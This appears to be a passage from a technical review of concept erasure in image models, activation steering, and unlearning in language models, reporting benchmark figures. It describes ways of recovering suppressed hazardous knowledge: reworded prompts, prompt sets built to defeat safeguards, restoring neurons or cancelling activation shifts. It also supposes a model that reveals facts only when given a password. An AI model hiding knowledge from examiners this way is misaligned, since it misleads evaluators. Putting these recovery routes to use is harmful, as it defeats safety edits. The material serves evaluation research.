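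Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts. If the edited model may draw a horse at most 5% of the time, horse activations have to move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. Activations for other concepts would then have to move by at least 4.4 on average, compared with 1.5 if the concept being removed were castle. Whenever κ is above zero, it would be impossible to remove a concept perfectly without moving the activations for other concepts.

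### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

The researchers then used 13 methods to remove each of the five concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4. A classifier gave every image one of 65 labels. The removal score is the percentage of images from prompts naming the target that the classifier labelled as something else. The neighbour score is the edited model's accuracy in drawing neighbours, as a percentage of the original model's, and the last column gives the same measure for unrelated concepts such as cactus. All figures are averages over the five targets, except SAeUron's, which exclude castle because the method could not be tested on it.

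| Method | Kind | Removal | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| SLD | Run-time | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| SAFREE | Run-time | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
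| SEOT | Run-time | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| SAeUron | Run-time | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |

No method averaged both above 90 on removal and above 80 on neighbouring concepts. Nearly all damaged neighbouring concepts much more than unrelated ones.

The table also shows that a lot of the damage was avoidable. CPE removed the targets almost as completely as STEREO and kept about 54 percentage points more of the neighbours. When the target was cats, AdvUnlearn left no recognisable cats, even with indirect prompts that describe a cat's usual surroundings without naming it, and kept 72.4% of the neighbours. STEREO left cats in 7% of images and kept 27.6% of the neighbours.

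A few methods succeeded on individual concepts, which the averages don't show. On castle, SEOT scored 98.0 for removal and 98.2 for neighbours, and AdvUnlearn also passed both thresholds. UCE may have had successes too. The target appeared in an average of 10.5% of its images from indirect prompts, with a standard deviation of 23.4 across the five concepts, which is possible only if nearly all the failures came from a single concept. Wang and colleagues give scores for individual concepts for only seven methods, which don't include UCE.

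As the theorem predicts, STEREO did more damage where the overlap was larger. Its neighbour score fell from 31.96 for castle to 27.60 for cat, 14.71 for horse, 13.75 for bear and 1.81 for dog. But the choice of neighbours could explain much of this trend. Dog's neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and a model that cannot draw dogs cannot draw any of them. Four of bear's five neighbours are bears, four of horse's seven are horses, and only one of cat's five, kitten, is a cat in the everyday sense. The four animals rank in the same order by the share of neighbours that belong to the removed concept as they do by κ. The loss of labradors is therefore a case of dependence, which no change to the model's representation could prevent. The classifier hides this problem because it gives each image only one label, so a picture of a labrador counts as a successful removal of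 dogs.

Five further targets allow a fairer comparison. For snake, fish, tree and car, nearly every neighbour is an example of the target. STEREO's neighbour score fell only from 25.1 for snake (κ = 0.37) to 16.0 for car (κ = 0.83). The score for tree was slightly higher than for snake. Overlap may still matter, but its effect looks much weaker in this comparison.

Wang and colleagues also tried ESD on two newer models. On SDXL, a larger model of similar design, the neighbour score fell as κ rose, from 90.9 for cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0 for castle (0.72) and 77.1 for dog (0.92). Removal was weakest for dog, so stronger removal cannot explain the extra damage. On FLUX, which processes text and image together, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. They could not test the role of κ on FLUX because their estimate of it was close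 to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

### Gaps in the argument

The second step of the proof does not follow from the stated assumptions. Wang and colleagues argue "by continuity" that because the horse activations must move, everything within the radius ρ must move too. But a continuous movement can shrink to zero with distance, and the activation for a donkey prompt does not have to move, because that prompt never produced a horse.

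Suppose all horse activations sit at 0 on a line and all donkey activations at 6, with L = 0.174 and ρ = 6. An edit moves the horse activations to 6 and leaves the donkeys where they are. Prompts for horses now produce donkeys, so the removal is complete. The edit is also smooth enough, because the probability of a horse changes by 1 over a distance of 6. The widened regions run from −6 to 6 and from 0 to 12, so κ is 0.5. The theorem would then require the donkeys to move by at least 2.9, but this edit doesn't move them. *SuMa* (2025) describes a real method based on a similar idea. It maps the directions that represent the target onto those of a similar concept, so a prompt for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck.

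The bound therefore also has to assume that an edit which moves the activations for horses moves those for nearby concepts too. Current methods tend to do this. When TRUST removed horses, it moved horse activations by 15.8 on average, those of ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those of castles and cars by 3.1. A more selective method could behave differently.

The step from volume to prompts is also doubtful. κ is a share of the horse region, but γ is an average over prompts about every other concept, weighted equally. The experiment's vocabulary has 64 other concepts, and only seven are neighbours of horse. If every prompt about those seven had an activation in the shared region and no other prompt did, the share of prompts in that region would be 11%, not the 81% the proof assumes. Averaging over only the neighbours would make the assumption more plausible, but it would change what the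 theorem proves.

L only limits how much a given movement in activations can change an image, so a large movement might change nothing that matters. When ESD removed dog, it moved the neighbours' activations by 235 in a later layer, the furthest for any of the five targets, yet those neighbours kept 93.5% of their original accuracy. Castle's neighbours moved by only 128 but kept 83.0%. A filter that deletes finished pictures of horses removes horses without moving any activation. Wang and colleagues present the theorem as applying to any mechanism, but it does not cover this filter, because the filter breaks the smoothness assumption.

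Even if these gaps were closed, the theorem would apply to one trained model at a time, because it takes the overlap as given. The estimated overlap for castle is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, and within v1.4 it falls from 0.77 early in generation to 0.20 near the end. The argument doesn't rule out a model that stores horses and donkeys further apart, and Wybitul and colleagues reduced the damage in small language models by separating biology during training. Wang and colleagues have shown that 13 current methods damage neighbours selectively, but have not proved that every method must, even on this model.

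### Other kinds of neighbour

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of relations between concepts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and pairs targets with objects that look similar (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people often mention together (sun and moon). They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the retained concept in three of these groups.

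| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The losses among common pairs are surprising, since the sun and the moon are easy to tell apart. Damage evidently spreads even between concepts that don't look alike. The words "sun" and "moon" often appear in the same captions, which may have led the model to link them.

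UCE seems to do less damage partly because it removed less of the target. The classifier still recognised the target object in 41.8% of images after UCE, compared with 8.1% after Receler. For artists, UCE and MACE removed the target about equally well, leaving it recognisable in 21.1% of images after UCE and 20.2% after MACE. UCE kept 12 percentage points more of the similar artists than MACE did, but MACE was better at removing the target when prompts described it in different words.

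A classifier can also miss damage that people notice. After UCE removed cats, images of related animals were usually still recognisable, but their score for freedom from visual flaws, such as misplaced body parts and blurring, fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people compared pairs of images of retained concepts and generally preferred the original model's images to UCE's.

Amara and colleagues tried to protect related concepts by adding them to the retain set. Adding tiger and panther improved the images of related animals but did not restore their original quality. But cats, the concept being removed, gradually reappeared as the researchers added more similar animals. Ko and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a language model.

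### Colours, positions and counting

Removing a concept can also damage a model's output on unrelated prompts. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models could still combine ordinary objects after losing the ability to draw nudity. One prompt was for a green banana and a brown dog. An edited model may leave out the dog or draw it green.

Researchers applied 17 concept-removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how several skills changed. On average, scores fell by 41% for placing objects correctly relative to each other, 29% for matching colours to objects, 23% for drawing the right number of objects, and only 10% for shape. The original model was already poor at placement, scoring 0.117 out of 1, so a small absolute change produces a large percentage. Four methods that nearly ruined the model also make the average declines larger.

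Methods that removed nudity equally well did very different amounts of damage. Six methods removed it from all 200 test images, but among these, EraseDiff lowered the average score for combining objects by 84% and ResAlign-u lowered it by only 3%. Nearly all of EraseDiff's damage was therefore avoidable. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the images without changing the average score, although its placement score fell by 31%. The researchers describe a consistent trade-off between removal and these skills, but they also call the damage "neither uniform nor inevitable", which fits their figures better.

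The damage was greater on prompts closer to the removed concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues made each nudity prompt harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", and measured how well the images matched the new prompts. ACE's score fell by 15% and ResAlign-u's by 11%. UCE's fell by only 2%, but it had removed nudity from 93.5% of the images. Testing only on bananas and dogs would have missed most of the damage to ACE.

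Researchers have begun to protect these skills directly. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the prompt's vectors during the early steps of generation, when the layout forms, to keep each retained adjective attached to its noun.

### A claim of precise removal

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, report removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with almost no loss. Their method works at run time and treats the damage as a problem of overlapping directions:

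1. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer and selects the features that are much more active for sexual prompts than for harmless ones.
2. It subtracts the selected features and runs the autoencoder again. Other features whose strength changes a lot must share directions with the target, so the method marks them for protection.
3. It adds up the selected features to get one direction for the target, and deletes the part of it that lies along the protected features. It then subtracts three times the remainder from the activation.

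The last step uses the same projection as Zhou and colleagues, but applies it to activations instead of gradients. It has the same weakness when the target lies mostly within the span of the protected directions, and linear edits of overlapping directions have other limits.

On the benchmark of inappropriate prompts, a detector found 5 exposed body parts, down from 646 before the edit. On ordinary captions, a score for how well images match their text barely changed, from 31.34 to 31.33, while UCE lowered it to 29.92. The edited model's images also differed very little from the original's, with a Fréchet inception distance (a statistical comparison of two sets of images) of 1.15. The paper compares this with distances of 16.6 or more for other methods, but the comparison may not be valid. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 17.87 for the unedited model on a set of ordinary captions, so the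 larger figures appear to be distances from real photographs, not from the original model's images.

The captions describe everyday scenes that have little to do with nudity. A stricter test would use prompts for swimmers, classical sculptures or medical illustrations, where a model edited to remove nudity is most likely to fail. The removal is also incomplete, since the edited model still produced the unwanted content 34.6% of the time, down from 98.7%, on prompts from P4D, a set designed to defeat such safeguards.

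## Suppressing a concept while the model runs

Developers can also suppress a concept by steering a language model while it runs. This requires no retraining, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *CRISP* (2025) points out that steering is therefore much less useful when the developer releases the model openly.

### From contrasting answers to a direction

The standard method is contrastive activation addition. Suppose the biology tutor tends to agree with students' mistakes, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. To reduce it, the developer does the following:

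1. The developer collects questions that contain a mistake and writes two answers to each, one that agrees with the student and one that corrects the mistake.
2. The developer runs the model on both answers and records the activations, h⁺ for the agreeing answer and h⁻ for the correcting one. Averaging the differences over all the questions gives a direction for each layer: v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻).
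3. The developer tries the direction at several layers and keeps the layer where it changes the behaviour most.
4. The developer chooses a strength α. While the model writes, each activation x at that layer becomes x + αv. A negative α makes the tutor less sycophantic.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two answers share, such as the subject of the question, but not other traits that regularly accompany the behaviour. If the agreeing answers also tend to be shorter, the direction represents brevity too, and steering against sycophancy will also make the tutor long-winded.

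Steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas LEACE changes an activation more the further it leans towards the concept. Suppose activations are at 3 along the sycophancy direction for sycophantic answers and at 0 for ordinary ones. Subtracting 3 moves the sycophantic answers to 0 but also moves the ordinary ones to −3, a value the later layers may never have received in training.

A steering direction may also contain unnecessary entries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) could set 85% to 96% of the entries in directions that control refusal to zero and keep most of the effect. However, the entries they removed are not necessarily the ones that cause collateral damage.

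### Choosing a strength under a budget

The damage tends to grow with the strength of the suppression, so the developer has to decide how strong to make it. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj proposed setting a limit on how much ability the model may lose and looking for the largest change in behaviour within that limit.

Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts), both up and down in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, which gives 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the layer first and then the strength. Scores on MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of common sense could each drop by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and Raj counted each drop at the pessimistic end of its margin of error. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

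The change in behaviour carried over almost perfectly. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.5 points on the original questions and 12.4 on the new ones. The limits on damage carried over less well:

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
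| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 cases kept their change in behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on every test. Raj cautions that sampling error alone can push a result past such a small limit, so some of these failures may not reflect a real loss.

Raj also checked whether the learned direction mattered by replacing it with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions computed after randomly swapping the labels on the answer pairs, and random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on other prompts about as much as the real one. On average, none of them noticeably changed the intended behaviour, so disturbance alone does not explain the change. Raj measured only behaviour with these controls, so they do not show whether the lost ability comes from the particular direction or from any push of that size.

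The budget protects only the abilities that the developer measures. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which the budget did not cover, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more when the steering was stronger.

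Multiple-choice tests can also mislead about whether steering has its intended effect. Another model graded the models' free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour being steered. Steering changed the sycophancy score as intended, lowering it from 2.29 to 1.35 or raising it to 2.77. But steering against hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, as did steering towards it. Some of Llama 3.1's steered answers never ended.

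### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can change how a model behaves without lowering any test score. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured these changes by steering about 50 behaviours in each of three models, at five strengths at which the text stayed fluent. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours in the study.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour measurably changed the other. Each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 side effects. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few exceeded one point. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policies raised the score for initiative by 1.09.

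In a small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects seem to depend on what the learned directions represent. Either the model uses some of the same internal structure to represent different behaviours, or the contrasting prompts differed in more than the intended behaviour.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. It ranged from elaborate answers, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step help, to short, punchy ones. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern reflects more than word count.

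When the researchers removed this axis from their table of effects, roughly half of the couplings stayed largely unchanged, and at least 80% kept the same sign. The axis accounts for most of the large effects, so a steering direction without it might do much less damage. This is untested, because the researchers removed the axis only from the table, not from the model.

Overlap between directions predicted the side effects of steering poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation. The overlap between two directions is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers, but the side effects often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

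The researchers predicted side effects better when they estimated how the later layers transform a direction. Among the 10% of side effects it ranked strongest, this method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common one. Damage therefore depends on later processing as well as on overlap within one layer.

These findings rely on a language model's scores. A second model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but a human rater's ranking of the answers met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours.

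### Clamping a feature

A developer can also take a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Clamping sets the strength of one feature, f, to a chosen value c, which changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c − f)d,

where d is the feature's direction. A large positive c amplifies the feature, zero deletes it, and a negative c pushes the activation the opposite way.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used clamping to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. They found 52 features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, and amplified the one that increased refusals most. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on MMLU and on grade-school mathematics.

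| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower on these tests because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. The researchers found no refusals in its responses. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other option.

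To test whether the loss was related to safety, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers and claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores fell too, sometimes by more than when they amplified the refusal feature. In a sample of 250 prompts, a clamp value of 12 also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 5.8% to 30%.

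If the damage came from a special link between safety and general ability, the philosophy feature should have done little harm. Both experiments forced one feature to a high value whatever the text was about, which suggests but doesn't prove that this intervention caused the damage. The evidence covers only two features, and the researchers found the philosophy feature in the same refusal, so it may not be entirely unrelated to safety.

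### Clamping features to remove biology

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) clamped features to suppress the hazardous biology in WMDP. They tested only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so that lucky guesses would not count as knowledge.

In one example, the question was about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the feature was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. With the feature deleted, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 99%, presumably because the rest of the activation contained enough information. Clamping the feature to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with the same confidence. Effective clamping therefore pushes the model away from the concept instead of just removing it.

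Clamping 10 to 20 features removed about as much knowledge from Gemma 2 2B as RMU did. Clamping hurt performance more on unrelated MMLU questions but did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they would not reveal a loss of knowledge about natural selection.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the directions of the biology features mattered. They still used those features to detect biology text, but whenever one was active, they clamped a random feature instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than clamping the biology features and harmed the prediction of web text more. On the older Gemma 2B, clamping random features removed knowledge just as well. In that model, clamping may have worked mainly by disrupting the model whenever biology text was detected, which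 would make it more like a filter than the removal of a concept.

### Acting only when the concept appears

Much of the damage from steering is needless, because steering also affects prompts that have nothing to do with the concept. Conditional steering avoids this by checking each prompt first and steering only when the prompt involves the concept.

O'Brien and colleagues used a separate model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and clamped the refusal feature to 12 only for the unsafe ones. Compared with clamping it for every prompt, this raised MMLU accuracy from 36.0% to 66.2% and reduced refusals of safe prompts from 68.4% to 9.1%. But the classifier missed some unsafe prompts, so refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 96.0% to 85.9%.

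Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built the test into the clamping method:

1. They select features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set.
2. For each prompt, they calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active.
3. They compare that share with a threshold, which 95% of the retained texts do not exceed.
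4. If the share is above the threshold, they clamp all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they change nothing.

Muhamed and colleagues compared methods on Gemma 2 2B at settings that kept at least 99% of the original accuracy on selected MMLU questions. The model still correctly answered 59.2% of the hazardous biology questions it had reliably answered before when they used the unconditional clamping method of Farrell and colleagues, 50.0% with RMU, and 29.6% with the conditional method, which is not far above guessing. Since the damage to the MMLU questions was about equal, this is good evidence that the older clamping method was imprecise. The condition may not explain all of the improvement, because Muhamed and colleagues also changed how they selected features.

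Clamping only when a test selects the question makes the damage less frequent, but no less severe when it occurs. In an invented example, clamping lowers accuracy by 30 points whenever it is active. Wrongly selecting 5% of ordinary questions would then lower average accuracy on them by only 1.5 points, while selecting 60% of introductory virology questions would lower it by 18 points. Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold on general Wikipedia text, and their retained questions came from the same four distant subjects that Farrell and colleagues used. Their result is therefore little evidence about closely related subjects such as virology, which may well activate the same features as hazardous biology.

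Another conditional method had a less clear advantage. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used ten biology features to detect hazardous text, then clamped a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But accuracy on the retained MMLU subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU scored 58.3%. On a score that combines forgetting and retention, the method was only slightly higher, at 0.82 against 0.81. It also had better data, using harmless biology papers to choose its features, while RMU's retain set was only Wikipedia text.

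Even with a condition, carefully written prompts can still draw the knowledge out, according to *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025).

### How much of the damage comes from the method

The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that change one setting at a time. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with two refusal features, here called A and B, at a range of clamp values.

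| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Feature A at 2.5 | 76.5% | 62.0% | 38.9% |
| Feature B at 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| Feature B at 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| Feature B at 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Feature A at 2.5 and feature B at 2.0 made the model refuse the same share of unsafe prompts and nearly the same share of safe ones. But A lowered the mathematics score by 40 points and B by only 2. Using B instead of A would therefore have avoided nearly all of the damage to mathematics without retraining the model.

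The strength of the suppression matters just as much. Raising B from 2.0 to 3.0 gained less than 6 points in refusals but lost almost 70 in mathematics. A lower setting preserves nearly all of the model's arithmetic ability, but a developer who tested only the highest setting might conclude that refusal and arithmetic are deeply entangled.

The choice of layer may also affect the size of the side effects. Raj steered each behaviour by the same relative amount at seven depths and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average side effect was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the models, and only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the layers Raj had chosen for their effect on the intended behaviour were 35% to 52% of the way through. Choosing a layer only for its intended effect may therefore increase the side effects. Alternatively,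 steering at this depth may change all behaviours more, in which case weaker steering there could work as well as stronger steering elsewhere.

Better settings do not remove all the damage. Clamping feature B at 2.0 still lowered the MMLU score by 4.6 points. This loss could come from entanglement between refusal and the knowledge MMLU tests, or from clamping the feature on every prompt, including exam questions that gave the model nothing to refuse. On Phi-3 Mini, adding the condition recovered most of the loss on exam questions by leaving most of them unsteered, so the result does not show that the model can keep its knowledge while the feature is active.

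## Testing whether the concept is gone or only hidden

Steering doesn't change the weights, so the target knowledge is still there. Unlearning does change them, so a low score on the target could mean either that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it when asked. A method that only hides knowledge can leave most of the underlying structure intact, and may spare neighbouring concepts for that reason. Comparing it with a more destructive method at equal test scores would then be unfair, because the two methods would have removed different amounts of knowledge.

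Knowledge is hidden if it is still in the weights and someone can bring it back without supplying the facts again, for example by rewording the question, altering the activations or retraining the model on other data. It is gone if only teaching the facts again restores it. Nobody can try every way of bringing a fact back, so a test can prove that knowledge was hidden but cannot conclusively prove that it is gone. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes the two.

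### An audit of 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Anthropic published an audit of public models trained with various methods to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap (2026) concluded in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A Chinese news report on the audit, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures.

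The usual WMDP test records which of four lettered options the model picks, and some of the unlearned models scored little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

Suppose a model originally gave the text of the right answer a probability of 20% and each wrong answer 2%. If unlearning cuts these to 0.2% and 0.02%, the model will almost never write the right answer, but the right answer is still ten times as likely as each wrong one. Answering a multiple-choice question by letter also requires the model to connect an answer to its label, and unlearning may break that connection without removing the model's knowledge of the fact.

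The ranking alone is not conclusive. Fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions have any match in the WMDP forget set, so even perfectly removing that text would leave many answers in the model. A model may also rank some answers correctly because the wrong ones look implausible.

The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In several models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Two unlearning methods, CUT (the forerunner of RMU) and K-FADE, had shifted the models' activations in a common direction across cybersecurity questions. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling a shift in one direction is far too small a change to supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the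 models must have kept most of those answers.

Shone and Dunlap found that the models masked their knowledge in two ways, which probably do different kinds of collateral damage. In some models, including those made with the methods that looked most successful on the lettered test, cybersecurity text had become a trigger that disrupts later computation. Such a model would probably also give worse answers to people who mention the subject for good reasons, as when a harmless preface about biosecurity made an RMU model answer a question about plants with gibberish.

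Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (another unlearning method) instead blocked the answer in their last layers, after it seemed to have formed partway through. 新智元 reports that training had raised the activity of a group of neurons that respond to text on any subject, by 3 to 50 times for most of these methods and by hundreds of times for TAR. This may help explain why gradient ascent damages knowledge far from its target.

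### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

An earlier experiment reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. The retraining gets the model to attempt answers again but cannot teach it the facts held back for the test, so if accuracy on those facts rises, the model must have kept them.

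The researchers used four sets of facts: the years of major events, MMLU questions divided by subject, a filtered version of WMDP, and invented birthdays that they first taught to the model. They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. 新智元 reports that retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's summary of the work, reports that no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining in any of the four sets.

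That was true even at strengths that had begun to destroy the model. A developer can therefore severely damage a model's useful abilities and still leave the target knowledge in the weights, so such damage is not evidence of thorough removal.

The researchers also ran a check in which they knew the information had survived. They trained invented birthdays into one set of layers, then ran gradient ascent only on other layers. Retraining recovered the birthdays, as it should have. The researchers have since updated the paper's results, but a later note on Roger's summary says the conclusion of this check did not change.

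The test can miss facts the model still stores if the unlearning method also makes the model resistant to retraining, because accuracy on the held-out facts could then stay low. The same discussion describes a hypothetical model that recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. An examiner without the password might wrongly conclude that the model no longer stores those facts.

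### Asking the question differently

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, but most users can only send it questions. A weaker test is therefore whether rewording a question brings the knowledge back. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft ran this test. They trained the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the weights, and two only add material to the prompt.

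The forgetting score approaches 1 as a model becomes statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on the forgotten authors. The two prompt methods scored below 0.01 when they had to suppress 20 authors. The researchers then tested the other four methods with questions about two forgotten authors, which a second model reworded in eight styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

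| Method | Forgetting score | Retained ability | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3% |

Without any unlearning, 87.5% of answers leaked. By this measure, the four methods reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points, so we can learn little about their precision from how they preserved useful ability about equally well.

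But the leakage rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues do not give a rate for a model that had never read about these authors, and such a model would sometimes guess correctly. In their leading example, the SimNPO model says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, an answer the surname suggests. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the judge still scored the answer at 0.739.

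Other leaks are hard to attribute to luck. For example, the AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, as an award the author had won. The experiment shows that a model can get a near-perfect forgetting score and still leak real information, but it had too few questions (40) and too unreliable a judge to show how much of the leakage was real.

Leakage also depended heavily on the style of question. Multiple-choice rewordings leaked least for every method, at 45% to 70%. Benchmarks such as WMDP use multiple-choice questions, which may be among the worst at revealing what a model still knows. Questions translated into seven other languages leaked 2.95% of the time, but the researchers counted those leaks by overlapping words, so this rate is not comparable with the others.

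### Recoveries that are not genuine

Tests for hidden knowledge can also overstate how much a model retains. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information, teaching it the knowledge the test is meant to detect. They also found that results vary a lot between tasks. Deeb and Roger's design avoids the first problem only if the facts are independent, which is easier to guarantee for random birthdays than for questions about biology.

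A reader of Roger's summary raised a subtler objection. Even if someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the cut might leave a gap of a recognisable shape, and a little retraining on the subject might let the model fill in the rest. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* includes the reply that such a gap offers little protection, because an attacker could fill it too. The reply seems right about safety, but the distinction between removed and hidden facts still matters when judging damage, because a method that really removed the facts would already have done whatever damage removal causes.

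Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has regained usable knowledge. In August 2026, a researcher tested six versions of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Altering the activations raised the RMU version's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28% to 54%, compared with 73% for the original model. But when the researcher asked for written answers to a sample of the questions that the model had switched from getting wrong to getting right, only 40% of the answers gave reasoning that supported the correct option, as did 47% for a variant of RMU.

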